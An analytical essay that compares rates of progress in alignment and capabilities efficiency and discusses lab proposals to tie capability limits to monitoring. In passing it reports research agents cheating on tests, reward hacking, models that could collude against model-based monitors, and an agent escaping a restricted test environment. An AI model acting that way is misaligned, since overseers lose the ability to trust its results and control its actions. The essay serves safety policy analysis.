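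The team's monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Cheating is a problem in capabilities research too, but a fake improvement there is likely to come to light when customers use the model, while a model that only seems honest could go unnoticed for much longer.

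Still, some capabilities research isn't well specified either. Someone has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive training run and whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. METR believes AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. If automation speeds up only the parts of research that are easy to score, both fields will still have slow parts.

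The easily scored part of alignment includes nontrivial problems that labs have worked on for years, such as jailbreaks, deception under pressure and hidden uncertainty. The agents reduced all three failures without a stronger model to copy, and a full 48-hour search for each failure cost no more than about a day of a researcher's pay. Petri extends this kind of scoring to open-ended conversations, but it requires trusting the model that acts as judge.

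For failures with good tests, automation probably helps alignment at least as much as capabilities, because the experiments are so cheap. The case for a capabilities advantage is stronger where tests are slow or don't exist, but no study has measured what automation adds there. The main constraint is therefore new tests. Another 150 methods would cost roughly a thousand dollars, but people still have to find a failure, write questions that detect it, and read enough answers to be sure the score measures that failure.

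## What would a gap between the two rates imply?

If capabilities efficiency improves faster than alignment efficiency, alignment becomes a larger share of the cost of building a model with a given level of ability, and developers have more reason to skip it. Such a gap wouldn't prove that models are becoming less safe, and models might not be safe enough even if the two rates were equal, because more capable models may need better alignment.

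### The ratio when both targets stay fixed

Suppose alignment training costs a fraction s of what capability training costs. Let c be the annual factor for capabilities efficiency and a the annual factor for alignment efficiency. After t years, reaching the original level of ability costs 1/c^t as much as before, and reaching the original level of alignment costs 1/a^t as much. So

alignment cost / capability cost = s(c/a)^t

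InstructGPT's alignment training took a little under 2% as much compute as pretraining, so 2% is a reasonable value for s. The Rosetta Stone study estimated c at about 6. Nobody has measured a, so the value of 2 here is invented. The table starts from a $100 million training run and keeps the price of compute constant. The last column swaps the two rates.

| | At the start | After three years, a = 2 and c = 6 | After three years, a = 6 and c = 2 |
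|---|---|---|---|
| Capability training | $100 million | $463,000 | $12.5 million |
| Alignment training | $2 million | $250,000 | $9,300 |
| Ratio | 2% | 54% | 0.07% |

In the middle column, the cost of alignment falls by a factor of eight but rises 27-fold relative to the cost of capability training. The two costs would be equal after about 3.6 years (ln 50 / ln 3).

Small errors in the rates compound quickly. The Rosetta Stone estimate has a range of 1 to 50. If *a* is still 2, then after three years alignment would cost 0.25% as much as capability training at the low end of that range and 312 times as much at the high end. The formula can therefore illustrate the effect of a gap, but it isn't useful for forecasting.

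The formula also assumes that both targets stay fixed, so it describes a developer who, three years later, builds a model only as capable as the original. Leading labs instead put the savings into more capable models. Suppose a lab keeps spending $100 million on capability training and the old level of alignment is still good enough. With the same two rates, alignment would cost 0.25% as much as capability training after three years, rather than 54%. The relative cost of alignment would rise for developers well behind the leaders.

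Even for those developers, 2% may be too low a starting point, because it leaves out both human labels and testing, such as OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

### When more capable models need better alignment

The old level of alignment probably won't be good enough for leading labs. Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000 actions a day and one in a thousand does some harm. If the agents take twice as many actions next year, that rate has to halve to keep the number of harmful actions the same. It has to fall further if each harmful action also does more damage, for example because the agents now control payments.

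Let r be the factor by which the cost of the required alignment would grow each year if methods stayed the same. For a lab with a constant budget for capability training, the ratio after t years is then

s(r/a)^t

The formula no longer includes the capabilities rate, c. That rate still matters indirectly, because faster progress in capabilities probably raises r. But alignment keeps up only if a is at least as large as r, whether or not a is larger than c.

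The size of r depends on how quickly the failure rate falls with more training. Under the power law used earlier for error rates, halving the failure rate takes 16 times as many examples if the exponent b is 0.25 and 4 times as many if b is 0.5. Suppose the acceptable failure rate halves every year and compute grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| c | a | r | Alignment cost relative to capability training after three years |
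|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 16% |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1% |

The relative cost of alignment rises from 2% to 38% when alignment efficiency and capabilities efficiency improve at the same rate, and to 16% even when alignment efficiency improves faster. In the last row, alignment efficiency improves more slowly than capabilities efficiency, but fast enough to meet the requirement at a falling cost.

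A lab might instead keep its spending at 2%. In the first row's case, its model's failure rate would then fall by a factor of about 1.57 a year (6^0.25), while the acceptable rate fell by a factor of 2. If the model started at an acceptable 1%, after three years it would fail 0.26% of the time, about twice the new limit of 0.125%.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks something like this is happening. The graphs in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) show Barak's intuitions rather than data. In one, alignment, including how well models follow the developer's specification, improves as models become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Barak lists dishonesty, vulnerability to attacks and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) as unsolved problems. Barak also writes that models are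 far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses, and that alignment research has to expand from single conversations to huge numbers of agents working together.

Progress varies across individual targets. Anthropic's honesty scores have nearly reached the test's maximum, for example, while Meta's fell. The required level matters most, and setting it means judging how much harm is acceptable, so two people could agree on every measurement of a model's behavior and still disagree about whether there is a shortfall.

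Barak's third graph gives some reason for optimism. Models have arguably passed the point where people can supervise them reliably, but alignment has continued to improve because models can monitor other models. This works only while models don't scheme or collude much. If they began to, labs would lose their cheapest form of supervision, and reaching the same level of alignment could suddenly cost more than the year before, which would put the annual factor for alignment below 1.

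### Would developers still pay?

A rising ratio matters partly because it increases what a lab could gain by moving its alignment money to capability training. With c at 6, a lab whose alignment spending equals 2% of its capability budget would gain the equivalent of about four days of progress (ln 1.02 / ln 6 of a year) by moving that money. At 54%, it would gain 88 days. A lab in a close race might ignore a four-day advantage, but it would find three months much harder to give up.

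Safety measures can already delay a lab's work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The main reason to doubt that developers would skip alignment is that they couldn't sell an unaligned model. The 2023 essay *Is AI alignment on track?* argues that base models were useless to nearly everyone until RLHF made them usable by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size, so even if alignment added 54% to a model's cost, it would be much cheaper than building a larger model.

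However, this argument covers only the alignment that customers notice. People stop using an assistant that ignores their instructions, but most of them never find out how well it resists a determined attacker. FAR.AI found that some commercial models are very easy to break, so companies can evidently sell models without strong defenses. If alignment became relatively more expensive, developers would be most tempted to cut these less visible defenses.

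Cheap methods can also spread from one developer to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "race to the top" in which a company publishes its safety methods and rivals adopt them, with competition for staff and customers adding to the pressure to do so. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. He is not a neutral judge, since Anthropic was founded on this theory, but methods do spread. For example, outside researchers soon copied OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

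A rival's decision to adopt an alignment method depends more on the method's cost than on how fast that cost has fallen compared with the cost of capabilities. A filter that adds 1% to running costs is easy to adopt, even if the cost of capabilities has fallen faster. A gap between the two rates would therefore do less damage if alignment was cheap to begin with.

People who want a model to help with an attack don't want it to refuse, so they won't pay for alignment at any price. To them a is irrelevant, and c determines how soon they can afford a dangerous model. At an annual factor of 6, a $100 million training run costs $463,000 three years later. At 16, the low end of MIRI's catch-up estimate, it costs about $24,000. They may not need to train a model at all, since they can download one and remove its refusals. Barak lists the growing abilities of open-source models in biology and hacking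 among the developments governments are failing to prepare for. More efficient alignment methods would do little about this problem, which calls for defenses outside the model, such as better computer security.

Faster progress in alignment could also have a downside. *Is AI alignment on track?* suggests that poor alignment may be the main thing stopping companies from deploying fully autonomous agents. If so, more efficient alignment would bring those agents into use sooner and raise the level of alignment they need. In the formula, an increase in a would also increase r. The effects on deployment are therefore worth counting, but they are a weak argument against improving alignment, since companies may deploy the agents anyway.

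### Work that has to happen in sequence

Some alignment researchers object to comparing rates of progress at all, because they think the hardest part of alignment has to be done in sequence. An example is finding the right concepts for describing what an AI system wants and then building a theory on them. Many researchers can label data or study a model's behavior in parallel, but they can't build the theory until someone has found the concepts.

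Suppose the sequential steps take S years, the rest would take today's researchers P years, and more people or better tools speed up the rest by a factor of k. If the rest can start only after the sequential steps, then

years needed = S + P/k

If S is 10 years and P is 20, the work takes 30 years at today's pace. Making the parallel part ten times faster cuts this to 12 years, and making it a hundred times faster cuts it only to 10.2 years. If dangerously powerful AI is 11 years away, the hundredfold speed-up would be just enough. But if the research behind that speed-up also improved capabilities and brought the date forward by two years, alignment would be too late, even though it had progressed much more than capabilities.

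Published efficiency gains provide almost no evidence about S. They come from methods that use fewer labels, fewer training examples or filters that need less compute, and researchers can test most of these methods in days or weeks. Alignment efficiency could improve tenfold in a year without any progress on the sequential steps.

One reply is that alignment may not depend on a long chain of theoretical discoveries. Barak doesn't think alignment is just missing "one clever idea" and expects progress to come from using more compute productively and from repeated experiments. These experiments also run in sequence, because each one builds on the last, but they can be short. In Chen and colleagues' study of automated research, training each method took about half an hour.

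AI could also speed up the sequential steps. If it made them three times as fast and the rest ten times as fast, the 30 years in the example would shrink to 5.3. Some steps can't start until models are good enough. According to *Is AI alignment on track?*, Constitutional AI didn't work in 2020. Extra years before then would have done little to help develop that method.

These replies are convincing for failures that researchers can already measure, but weaker for failures that appear only in systems more capable than today's or that take months to show up. Barak thinks AI will help with alignment research but won't be a "magic bullet". He also thinks labs can't wait for AI to solve alignment, because they are already using it in higher-stakes work.

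Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more pessimistic. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. The disagreement is mostly about how large S is and how much AI can shrink it. Measuring a or c wouldn't settle that, so comparing the two rates can't tell us how many years of work remain.

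### Tying capability limits to safety

If alignment is falling behind, labs can also slow down capabilities. Amodei proposed this in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

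In November, Pachocki proposed a more specific rule. Labs would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, one such tool would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Labs would also agree on how to test models and check one another's safety claims.

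A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, turned this into two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. They say there should be limits, which can change over time, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that crossing each threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't give a number for this threshold, name anyone to enforce the rule or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

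Anthropic's proposals limit time rather than ability. In his second essay, Amodei outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

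The first formula would apply again if capabilities truly paused. The level of alignment that models need should then rise much more slowly, and any improvement in methods would help close the gap. The table shows how much alignment efficiency would improve during each waiting period, again using invented annual factors.

| Waiting period | Gain if a = 2 | Gain if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 7% |
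| 60 days | 12% | 34% |
| 90 days | 19% | 56% |

If alignment falls short by a factor of two or more, none of these periods is long enough to close the gap. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait far too short. The gains could be larger than the table suggests, because Anthropic can use the new model for safety research during the wait. But Anthropic can also continue capabilities research with older models, so the wait isn't a true pause. Amodei describes it as a small first step.

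People also disagree about pausing AI development. Amodei considers stopping it both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Barak doesn't think a pause is practical either, and doubts that governments would use the time well. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China, because Lifland thinks alignment needs much more time than the US lead provides.

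### A limit on perplexity would leak

OpenAI's rule depends on a measure that covers only pretraining, so a lab could stay under the limit and keep making its models more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) estimated that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading labs, a perplexity limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to them, especially if a limit pushed labs to put all their effort into other stages of training.

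Kaplan, who had already shown that perplexity misses gains from reinforcement learning, raised two further objections. Labs could avoid the limit by changing their training so that perplexity looks worse without making the model any weaker. A limit could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practice) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

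The last objection is the most serious for alignment, because the rule could increase the alignment work needed while slowing only part of capabilities progress. Kaplan suggests also tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Comparisons between labs would still be difficult because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on its training data, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful, at least for tracking one lab's progress over time.

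### What an alignment efficiency figure could add

OpenAI wrote in a policy statement that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress." A rule based on that idea has to require a level of safety before a lab can cross a limit, and an efficiency figure can't show whether a model has reached that level. A lab could make its refusal training ten times more efficient and still have a model that evades its monitors.

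One of Anthropic's milestones has this form. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It gave itself until January 2027 and reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished in October 2026. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic reached that level, but the goal doesn't include how much money or time the work took, so another lab couldn't use it to estimate what the same work would require.

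An efficiency figure would help with that kind of planning. Suppose a rule requires a level of refusal robustness that currently costs G times what a lab can afford. If capabilities stay at the limit and the target doesn't change, the expected wait is

years = ln G / ln a

The wait for a target that is eight times too expensive would be three years if a is 2 and about 14 months if a is 6. A government deciding whether to support a limit would want to know which is more likely. So would companies, which would have to forgo revenue from better models during the wait.

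The figure could also show whether smaller developers could meet the same standard. If only the richest labs could afford to meet it, the standard might drive the others out of the market or encourage them to ignore it. The figure would help regulators tell whether a lab met the standard by finding a better method, which it can reuse, or by spending far more than usual, which it might not do for the next model.

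For the November and December proposals, though, the most important figure would be the resources needed to understand and monitor a model. The studies of harmlessness, honesty and refusals don't measure that. To measure it, someone would first have to define a fixed level of monitoring, such as catching 99% of the sabotage attempts in a private test with no more than one false alarm per thousand tasks. Labs could then report the compute and human hours they needed to reach that level with each new model.

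If regulators rewarded labs for a good efficiency figure, labs would have a reason to choose easy targets or leave out some of their costs. The figure would be more trustworthy if outside evaluators set the target and checked the reported costs. It would also be more trustworthy if no lab's permission to train a stronger model depended on it.
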